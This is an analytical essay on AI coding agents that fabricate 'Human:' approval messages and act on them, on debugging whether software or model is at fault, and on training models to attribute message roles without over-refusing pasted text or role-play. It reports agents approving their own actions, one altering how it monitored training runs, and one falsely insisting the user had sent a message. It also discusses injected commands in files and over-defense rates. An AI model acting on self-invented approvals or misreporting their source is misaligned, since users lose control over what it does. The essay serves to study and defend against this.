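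Young and a colleague report in *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages* that they saw the error while Claude Code was monitoring training runs in an unsupervised loop. Between checks, the agent sometimes wrote itself a message beginning with "Human:" and then acted on it. Some of these messages asked it to change how it monitored the runs, and it did. The error occurred with both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

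A commenter on their post described a case from March. The commenter's agent had asked whether to commit some work and update a file of standing instructions. After a notice that another agent had completed an experiment, a reply appeared that approved both steps and specified a new default setting. The commenter interrupted to say they had not typed it. The agent agreed that the message was not the user's and said it would disregard it. Dwyer's agent had instead insisted that the user sent the disputed message, so a model's own account afterwards is poor evidence of what happened.

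These reports do not show how common the error is, because people notice it mainly when the invented message leads to something unwanted. They may never notice an invented approval for a step they would have approved anyway.

### A fault in the software or in the model

Dwyer's April article blames the harness, the software that runs the agent and assembles its input. On this view, the harness labels some of the model's internal text as coming from the user, which would explain why the model is so sure the user wrote it. If so, the model followed the tag correctly, and training it to rely more on tags would make the problem worse. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) argues more generally that correct labeling is a security requirement, because a trained model gives more influence to text with a privileged tag.

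Alternatively, the model may make two mistakes. It first continues the conversation past the end of its own turn and writes the user's side as ordinary text. This text is still in the assistant role, but the model later mistakes it for a real user message because of its style or an imitation marker such as "Human:". Ye and colleagues regard such cases as role confusion.

The public evidence offers some support for both a software cause and a model cause. Dwyer saw the error several times in one day and then not for months, which would fit either a faulty software release or a change in the model. After Dwyer's second article became popular, readers reported similar errors in other programs and with other companies' models, including on ChatGPT's website. A bug in Claude Code cannot explain those reports. Readers also noticed that the error tends to occur when a conversation approaches the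 longest input the model can handle. A model may well confuse speakers at that length, but software also tends to shorten the history at that point and could mislabel text in the process.

The most informative case comes from Cursor, a code editor that runs models from several companies. In May 2026 a user of Opus 4.7 reported, in *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript*, that the agent had offered three options and that a message the user had not sent had then appeared, choosing option B. The agent acted on this message, which began with "Human:" and a date and included imitations of the tags that Cursor puts around a user's request.

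The user supplied the request ID, and Cursor's staff confirmed two faults. The editor sometimes told the model to continue an interrupted reply when the reply was already complete. The model also repeated parts of the input format in its output, including the "Human:" label, and because the editor did not escape its tags, the repeated ones could look like a real message. The staff later said that the first fault had become much less common in newer versions, but that they were still tracking the second.

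In the forum thread *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, users got Opus 5 to produce text resembling that of a base model, one without chat training. Some did so through Anthropic's API, without any agent software in between. One commenter suspected a problem with role perception. The thread suggests that a model can lose the conversational format without agent software causing it, but it doesn't suggest that the model then mistakes its own words for a user's.

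To settle a particular case, an investigator needs the model's raw replies and the exact request the software sent next, including every role label. A screenshot or saved chat is not enough, because the software under suspicion produced it.

| Disputed sentence in the model's raw replies? | Its role in the next request | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Assistant | The model wrote the sentence and then mistook its source |
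| Yes | User | The model wrote the sentence and the software relabeled it |
| No | User | The software brought the sentence in from elsewhere, such as another agent |

For a closed model, even this log is incomplete. The harness sends a list of labeled messages, and the provider's servers apply the chat template, a step only the provider can check.

If the log shows the first pattern, researchers can send the same request many times and count how often the model treats the sentence as the user's. They could then remove the "Human:" label, shorten the conversation or reword the sentence, one change at a time, to find out which cue the model relies on. Dwyer's published cases do not include the logs needed for this analysis, so their cause is still unknown.

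### What Anthropic has changed

The closest thing to a statement from the developer is an entry in Anthropic's release notes for Claude Code. Anthropic writes that it now tells the model explicitly, in notices about background tasks, that nobody has typed anything. This is meant to keep the model from acting on "fabricated in-transcript approvals". The March case followed this pattern, since an invented approval came directly after a notice that another agent had finished.

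The remedy adds words to the model's input. This would do little if the software were relabeling the model's text as the user's, so Anthropic seems to regard these approvals as at least partly the model's error. The entry gives no frequency and does not mention Dwyer's cases.

Another entry describes Anthropic's fix for a software bug that made Claude Code treat scheduled tasks and automatic messages from other programs as keyboard input. Such a message can no longer approve a pending action in auto mode, in which the agent works with fewer interruptions. The bug could have given a message the user's authority, but it cannot explain the content of Dwyer's message, since no scheduled task would have contained the statement that the typos were "intentional".

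Both changes were made between May 21 and July 19, 2026, according to *What Claude Code Has Changed in the Past Two Months* (2026), a commentary on the release notes. In the same period, Claude Code stopped accepting approvals that one session passes on to another. An agent can still assign work to another agent, but its message no longer counts as a human's permission. The commentary recommends that message formats record each message's source and what it authorizes, as well as its role and content.

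An earlier bug may have made the problem worse. Anthropic found that Claude Code had repeatedly dropped the model's earlier reasoning from its input, so the model kept working "increasingly without memory" of why it had chosen its actions. The company links the bug to forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. The bug could also have removed evidence that a sentence was the model's own, although nobody has tested this.

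Anthropic's developer guide *Mid-conversation system messages* explains how an application can add a system message partway through a conversation with Opus 4.8. Applications no longer have to report a changed file or a shrinking budget in a user message, which the model would treat as coming from the person.

The same guide shows why a role tag does not prove that a person approved an action, even if the model reads the tag correctly. It recommends using a system message to pass on something the user typed while the agent was working, so the user's own words can arrive in the system role. In Anthropic's message format, a "user" message can also carry tool results, in separate blocks.

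### User-like text in the assistant role

The laboratory datasets do little to prevent this error. Wallace and colleagues rank a model's outputs below the user's messages, but their training examples show users and web pages conflicting with a higher authority. The ranking in IH-Challenge leaves out assistant text. Most of the mismatched examples discussed so far also put user-like text in a tool result.

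Dwyer's case suggests what to add. The following set is an illustration. An agent has listed five typos in a draft, and the same sentence, "Leave them as they are and deploy", appears in different places:

| Where the sentence appears | Correct next step |
|---|---|
| In a real user message | Publish the draft |
| In the agent's own earlier turn | Wait for the user's decision |
| In the agent's own turn, after an imitation "Human:" label | Wait for the user's decision |
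| In a report from another agent | Treat it as a suggestion and ask the user |

The first row is essential because without it, a model could learn to distrust every approval and keep asking for permission it already has. The words are the same in every row, so when the first row is included, the model has to use the text's real role.

These examples need an unusual loss mask. The loss normally includes all text in the assistant role, so ordinary training would make the model more likely to write the planted sentence. The developer should set the mask to 0 for that sentence and 1 for the correct response after it.

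Such training addresses only the second mistake, misreading the sentence. To discourage the model from writing the sentence, developers need training conversations in which the agent asks a question and immediately ends its turn, and the closing marker must count toward the loss. They could also use reinforcement learning to penalize any reply in which the agent answers its own request for permission.

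Some examples should be long, since users report the error late in conversations. Others should place a background notice between the agent's question and the invented answer. Logs of actual failures would be the best source of realistic cases, provided the developer first checks which role the invented answer had. If the software had put it in the user role, training the model to ignore it would teach the model to disregard a genuine tag.

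## Costs for pasted drafts, quoted dialogue and role-play

An agent that learns to disregard approvals it wrote itself must still handle text that appears in an unexpected voice for legitimate reasons. People paste chatbot answers into their messages, quote old conversations and write dialogue for games, and developers put sample conversations in system messages. Training on examples whose style doesn't match their role could make models worse at handling such text, though this isn't inevitable.

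The role tag identifies which role delivered a pasted passage, but not what the user wants done with it. The model has to read the rest of the message to work that out, and it can legitimately use a change of voice as a clue to where the request ends and the pasted text begins. Training on examples whose style doesn't match their role does harm if the target responses also teach the model to handle such text the same way every time, for example by ignoring assistant-like passages outside its own turn.

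### Correct behavior in six ordinary cases

A shop owner pastes in a draft reply to a customer, written in the tone of a chatbot. It opens with "Great question!", gives 30 days for returns and asks for a photo of the damaged lamp. The owner wants the grammar corrected, so the model should return the corrected reply. It should not ask the owner for a photo, refer to the return policy as something it said earlier, or warn about suspicious instructions. If the owner then asks whether 30 days is right, the model should check, because the figure comes from the draft and not from its own research.

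Suppose a user pastes in an old chat with speaker labels. In it, someone asks for a hotel in Porto, the assistant suggests one, and the last line, labeled "User:", is "Book it." The labels are ordinary characters, so they should not affect which role the model assigns to the message, but they are still strong evidence of who said what in the old chat. If asked who suggested the hotel, the model should answer that the assistant in the chat did. If asked for a summary, it should mention the booking request without booking anything. But if the user adds "carry on from here", the last line becomes part of the current request, and the model should start on the booking.

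A developer might show the desired tone by including a sample dialogue in the system message, in which a customer named Ana asks about order 4417. The model should follow the sample as the developer's demonstration, but it should not call the next customer Ana or look up that order, because the sample contains no real request from her. Some developers put their samples in real user and assistant messages instead. A model that relied only on the role tags would then treat the sample as a real exchange in which it had already helped Ana. The developer can prevent this by stating in the system message that the exchange is a sample, and the model can rely on that statement because it really is in the system role.

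Suppose a user playing a text adventure writes that the model's character, a ship's captain, opens the airlock. The model should continue the story with the airlock open, without objecting that it never wrote the line. The user might also type a mock system message announcing that the ship's computer has entered emergency mode. The model should make the computer behave accordingly in the story, but the message has the same authority as anything else the user types. It can change the plot, but it cannot lift a restriction that the developer has set.

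Role-play becomes riskier when the model has real tools. If a ship's captain in the game orders the logs erased, the model should not delete log files on the user's computer. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a rule that OpenAI's models should treat the side effects of their actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even when a task looks like a simulation.

Suppose a user asks the model to follow the steps in a file called setup.txt. The file arrives as a tool result, and a model should normally treat instructions in tool results as data. Here the user has delegated authority to those instructions, but only for the setup. That covers a step that creates a folder, but not one that sends the user's saved passwords to an outside address. The file also cannot lift a developer's restriction, because users cannot delegate authority they lack.

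A developer may begin the model's answer with an opening bracket to get structured data, or correct a date in an earlier answer. In both cases the text has the assistant role, and the model should work from it as it stands. If a user asks which day the model gave for a meeting, the answer is the corrected day. If the user asks whether the model composed every word itself, the role tag alone doesn't justify answering yes.

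### The published rules

*On OpenAI's Model Spec* shows that OpenAI's first rules on quoted text covered quotation marks, YAML, JSON and XML in any message. Few people who paste a draft use any of these. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company added clarifications in September 2025 on handling mistaken or "implicitly quoted" instructions. The same update introduced an order of authority that ranks OpenAI's fixed root rules highest, followed by system, developer and user instructions and finally guidelines, with no separate level for quoted text.

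In October 2025 OpenAI allowed for delegation that the user does not state explicitly. A model may sometimes treat relevant tool outputs as having implicit authority if doing so matches the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. For example, a coding agent could follow a project's style conventions file even if the user never mentioned it. An injected command has no such authority because it fails at least the first condition.

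The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from October 29, 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that it reorganized the document around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz, who compared the old and new texts, found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged". The new text has a longer discussion of following both the letter and the spirit of instructions. Under it, a model should consider other evidence about what the person wants and, if a request is ambiguous, cover the possible readings where it can. This works well for pasted text. For example, a user who pastes a list of chores without comment might want it tidied or might want the chores done, and a model can safely tidy the list and ask whether to do the chores.

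Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) uses the term "principals" for the parties whose instructions count, which are Anthropic itself, operators (the businesses and developers who build on Claude) and users. Documents, search results and tool results are not principals. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take into account that the email contains them but not follow them directly. If the user asks Claude to carry out the steps in a file, Claude is acting on the user's instruction, so it behaves as it would under OpenAI's rules.

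Under the constitution, role-play that the user has set up does not count as lying, so Claude can speak as a captain without violating its honesty rules. Claude should also be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic, so a user can play an Anthropic engineer in a story without gaining an engineer's authority.

The commentary *Open Problems With Claude’s Constitution* combines the rule about instructions with a rule against trusting information without trusting its source. A source's authority to give instructions can differ from its reliability about facts. A weather service has no authority to tell a model what to do, but its temperature reading is more credible than the user's guess. A user may want a pasted chatbot answer shortened even though it is wrong about the weather. A model that learned a single level of trust for each role would handle one of these cases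 badly.

The companies differ more in how they expect models to reach the right answer. OpenAI relies more on explicit rules, while Anthropic wants Claude to understand a situation well enough to construct the rules itself and to act well when rules don't anticipate the situation. Pasted text creates many such situations. Published intentions don't show how models behave, and Anthropic cautions on the web page for *Claude's Constitution* that Claude's behavior may not always reflect the document's ideals.

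### How careless training does harm

Suppose a developer builds 6,000 training examples in which assistant-like text appears outside the assistant's turn. Each passage contains a planted instruction or a false claim, and the target response always ignores it. A model can get every example right by ignoring assistant-like text, without looking at the role tag. If a shop owner then pastes in an assistant-like draft for editing, the model might return it unedited, leave half of it out, or answer with a warning.

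Adding 1,500 pasted passages that the model is supposed to use would make this rule fail on 1,500 of 7,500 examples, or 20 percent. The added passages need to appear in more than one role. If every usable passage were in a user message and every planted one in a tool result, the model could learn to ignore all assistant-like text in tool results. It would then fail when a user asked it to summarize a saved chat that it had to open with a tool.

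Training can also damage a model's understanding of quoted dialogue. Edelman and colleagues trained a model to identify the role of the message containing a snippet, regardless of the snippet's style. That is correct for their task, but a model might learn to ignore all changes of voice within a message. It would then struggle to find the customer's complaint in a phone transcript without speaker labels. Their test would not reveal this loss because it does not measure whether the model can identify who is speaking within a message.

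If a training question asks "Who wrote this?" and the target answer is always the sender of the message, the model learns to answer wrongly when a user means the speaker in a quoted dialogue or the person who composed the words. A developer can avoid this by using separate training questions for which message contains a line, who speaks it in the transcript, and whose writing it resembles.

A similar confusion arises in role-play. A training example in which a user falsely claims the model already agreed to something should teach the model that it did not agree. If the training set contains no role-play, the model may also learn to contradict every line a user writes for its character. The user would see this as a stubborn refusal to play along, though the model would be applying what it had learned about real conversations.

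### Paired harmless examples

The remedy is to pair examples that share a passage and differ only in either the request or the passage's real role. The illustrative pairs below use harmless passages, so learning what attacks look like doesn't help a model.

| Case | First example and response | Second example and response |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant-like draft | The draft is in the user's message, and the user asks what the model has said about returns: nothing so far, but the draft gives 30 days | The same text is in the model's own earlier turn: it said 30 days |
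| Old chat with labels | "Summarize this chat": a summary, and no booking | "Carry on from here": the model starts on the booking |
| Sample dialogue with Ana's order | A real customer asks where their order is: the model asks for the order number | A real customer gives Ana's name and order number: the model looks up the order |
| Mock system message that makes the ship's computer speak in rhyme | The player types it in the game: the computer rhymes | It appears on a web page the player asked about: the model reports it and the game stays the same |
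| Steps in setup.txt | "Follow these steps": the model carries them out | "Are these steps clear?": the model comments and runs nothing |
| Answer that gives Thursday for a meeting | The developer changed the model's own turn to Thursday: asked what it said, the model answers Thursday | The user pastes the Thursday version, but the model's turn has Tuesday: the model answers Tuesday |

The first and last pairs require the model to use the role tag, because the words to judge are the same in both examples. The second and fifth pairs keep the role constant and change the request, so a model that has only learned to obey or ignore a role gets one example in each pair wrong. A training set needs both types of pair. The developer should also write each passage in several styles, including plain ones, so that the model does not learn to treat assistant-like language as a sign that the example is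 about pasting.

OpenAI's tests of the Model Spec use a format that would suit these pairs. Each test consists of a short conversation, which can include messages in any role, and a brief rubric that helps a grading model judge the reply. In one test, the developer allows only one haiku per response, the user asks for three, and a reply passes only if it contains a single haiku. For the shop owner's draft, the rubric could require the reply to correct the text, keep the same return period, and not claim that the model wrote the original.

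Mowshowitz objects that many of the examples added in the new Model Spec have overdetermined answers, where several principles lead to the same response, and so teach little about hard cases. The objection applies to training sets too. The answer to an injected order to steal passwords is overdetermined in this way, because the training response is the same whether the model rejects the order for its role, its tone or its harmful content. Neither reading nor booking a hotel is harmful, so in the paired examples only the role or the request can decide the answer.

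### What tests of over-defense have measured

Over-defense means treating harmless text as an attack. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) introduced NotInject, a test for over-defense made up of 339 harmless prompts that contain words common in injections, such as "ignore". It tests guard models, which are separate classifiers that screen text before a chat model acts on it. Leading guard models classified only about 60 percent of the prompts correctly, not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing.

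NotInject measures sensitivity to certain words, but the shop owner's draft might contain none of them and stand out only by its voice. A guard model also usually just classifies the text, while a chat model trained to follow roles can interpret a command without acting on it.

Chat models show similar problems after injection training, as when StruQ and SecAlign models wrongly refused requests. In IH-Challenge, tasks that penalize needless refusals reduced these errors with little loss of robustness. The paired examples above would serve the same purpose for pasted text, although they could affect robustness differently.

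The closest existing test of draft editing is in *Meta-SecAlign*, whose 70B model became much better at paraphrasing commands. This is encouraging because the model had to work on an instruction without following it. But the commands were in a slot marked as data, while a pasted draft is in the same message as the request.

None of these tests involves editing an assistant-like draft, summarizing an old chat or playing a character, so they don't measure whether, or how much, the training harms those uses. Refusal rates alone would also be a poor measure, because a model might accept the task but silently leave out a paragraph, describe the draft as its own earlier answer, or correct the grammar and add a needless warning. A useful test would count each of these errors separately.

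It would also need a comparison, since long or muddled drafts are hard for any model. Researchers could write each draft in a neutral and an assistant-like version with the same facts, then measure the share of correct responses before and after training. If N is the share for neutral drafts and A the share for assistant-like ones, the cost of training is

cost = (N_after − A_after) − (N_before − A_before)

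Suppose a model scores 96 percent on neutral drafts and 94 percent on assistant-like ones before training, and 95 and 85 percent afterward. The gap has grown from 2 to 10 points, so training has lowered the score on assistant-like drafts by 8 points beyond any general decline. The same calculation works for chats with and without speaker labels, and for games with and without a mock system message.

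### A base-rate example

A model with a small error rate can still mishandle many honest messages, because honest pasting is far more common than attacks. In a hypothetical example, a chat service receives 200,000 messages a day in which users have pasted assistant-like text or dialogue for ordinary reasons. It receives another 1,000 a day in which similar text is part of an attack, such as a planted command that the user unknowingly copied from a web page.

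A model trained to be suspicious disregards the pasted text in 95 percent of the attacks and 1 percent of the honest messages. That makes 950 attacks and 2,000 honest messages a day. The chance that a passage it disregards was really part of an attack is

P(attack | disregarded) = 950 / (950 + 2,000) = 32%

About two thirds of the messages the model disregards are honest, even though it disregards only 1 percent of all honest messages. To reduce that share to one in ten, it could disregard only about 106 honest messages a day, or one in 1,900.

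Whether the training is worthwhile depends on how much harm a successful attack does compared with a spoiled message. Suppose the original model already resisted 500 of the 1,000 attacks and never disregarded honestly pasted text. Training then stops 450 more attacks a day and spoils 2,000 honest messages, which is worthwhile if a successful attack does more than 4.4 times as much harm as a spoiled message. An attack on an agent that can delete files or send money would easily do that much harm. An attack on a chat window without tools might not, since the worst result could be a strange answer.

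The trade-off is quite different for tool results. Suppose an agent also meets 1,000 attacks a day in web pages and files, but only 500 tool results contain user-like instructions that it should follow because the user has delegated authority to them. With the same error rates, it would stop 950 attacks and wrongly disregard five instructions. Suspicion of user-like commands therefore does much less harm in tool results than in user messages. A model that relies on style alone cannot take advantage of this difference.

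Better role attribution does not distinguish an honest paste from a copied attack within user messages, since both have the user role. But the model often does not need to distinguish them. If the user asks for a shorter version of a web page, the correct response is a shorter version, whether or not the page contains a planted command. The error rates in the example matter only for a model that decides whether text looks like an attack before deciding whether to use it. A model that works from the user's request can usually skip the first decision, and needs more caution only when the user has asked it to act on the pasted text.

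Small tests cannot establish an error rate as low as one in 1,900. A model that made no errors on 339 independent prompts, the size of NotInject, could still have a true error rate of up to about 0.9 percent (at 95 percent confidence), which would spoil nearly 1,800 messages a day in this example. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,900 would take about 5,700 honest pastes with no errors.

### Why a model should still use style

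A model that ignored style altogether would lose information that no tag contains, such as evidence that it wrote the text in a user message. G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct one-sentence summaries of news articles and asked whether it had written them. The summaries were in a user message, so the tag didn't show who wrote them. The model put the probability that it had written a summary at 85 to 88 percent for its own summaries and nearly zero for human ones.

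The model also attributed a base model's summaries to itself with similar confidence, so it was recognizing a style of writing more than its own past work. That may be enough for a user who asks whether a pasted reply sounds machine-written, but it would not prove that this particular model wrote the reply.

Role-play makes the cue much less reliable. G. had the same model write summaries as 22 different characters, then asked it, in its normal assistant manner, whether it had written them. It gave an 89 percent probability for the librarian's text but only 5 percent for the pirate's. When the model played the character that had written the text, the average was 78 percent. Even then it made odd mistakes. As a pirate, it gave a 97 percent probability that it had written the dragon's text, but as a dragon it gave only 30 percent for the pirate's.

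The explanation that G. proposes resembles the content score described earlier, which compares how likely a word is from a user and from a tool. Here the comparison is between the assistant and a character, and the measure is entropy, the model's average uncertainty about the next token:

ΔH = H_assistant(text) − H_character(text)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model's entropy on a pirate's summary is 2.4 when it reads as the assistant and 1.6 when it reads as the pirate. The gap of 0.8 suggests that the text is far from the assistant's usual writing. A librarian's summary might have an entropy of 1.5 in both roles, a gap of zero. Across the 22 characters, the assistant claimed the text less when the gap was larger, with a correlation of −0.81.

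When the model was judging as a character very unlike the assistant, the simple measure that worked best in G.'s comparison was how much better that character predicted the text than the assistant did. G. tried 22 other characters as the baseline instead of the assistant, and none worked as well across these cases. The evidence is correlational, and entropy cannot be the whole explanation, because the model found famous passages very predictable but correctly denied having written them.

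These results suggest that training on role tags could help with role-play. Suppose a model has been playing a pirate, and the user then asks, out of character, what it promised in the last scene. A model that relies only on style might well deny making the promise, because the line doesn't sound like the assistant. The assistant tag shows that the line came from the model's own turn. The experiment did not include such a conversation, so how often models make this mistake is unknown.

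Style is also the main evidence that someone has altered one of the model's turns. A developer's edit leaves the assistant tag unchanged, so a model that trusted only the tag would treat every sentence in the turn as its own. In the prefill study described earlier, Claude models were much more likely to call inserted reasoning foreign when it was in another model's style. Recognizing foreign text is useful if an attacker or a faulty program has changed the conversation's history. But some edits are legitimate, so the model should be able to say that a sentence does not resemble its writing and still continue from it.

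Style can also help when faulty software puts the model's own words under a real user tag. A model that detected the familiar phrasing could ask the user to confirm before publishing an article or deleting a file. Asking every time would annoy people who write like chatbots, so the model should ask only before actions that are hard to undo.

This suggests that the role tag should determine whether text can authorize an action, while style may only give the model a reason to check. An attacker who imitates the user's voice in a web page then gains no authority, and one who makes a real user message sound like the model can at most cause an unnecessary question.

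When a transcript has no speaker labels, a model may have to infer who is speaking from style and content alone. In a support call, for example, the person who describes a broken lamp is probably the customer, and the one who asks for an order number probably works for the shop. The model needs these inferences to summarize the call, but they don't change the role of the message that contains the transcript.

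Developers can check whether training has preserved such abilities by running G.'s authorship test and a test of unlabeled transcripts before and after fine-tuning. If the model gets better at identifying which message contains a snippet and its scores on these two tests hold steady, it has learned to distinguish where text appears from who wrote it. If those scores fall, the training has taught it to disregard style even where style is the right evidence.
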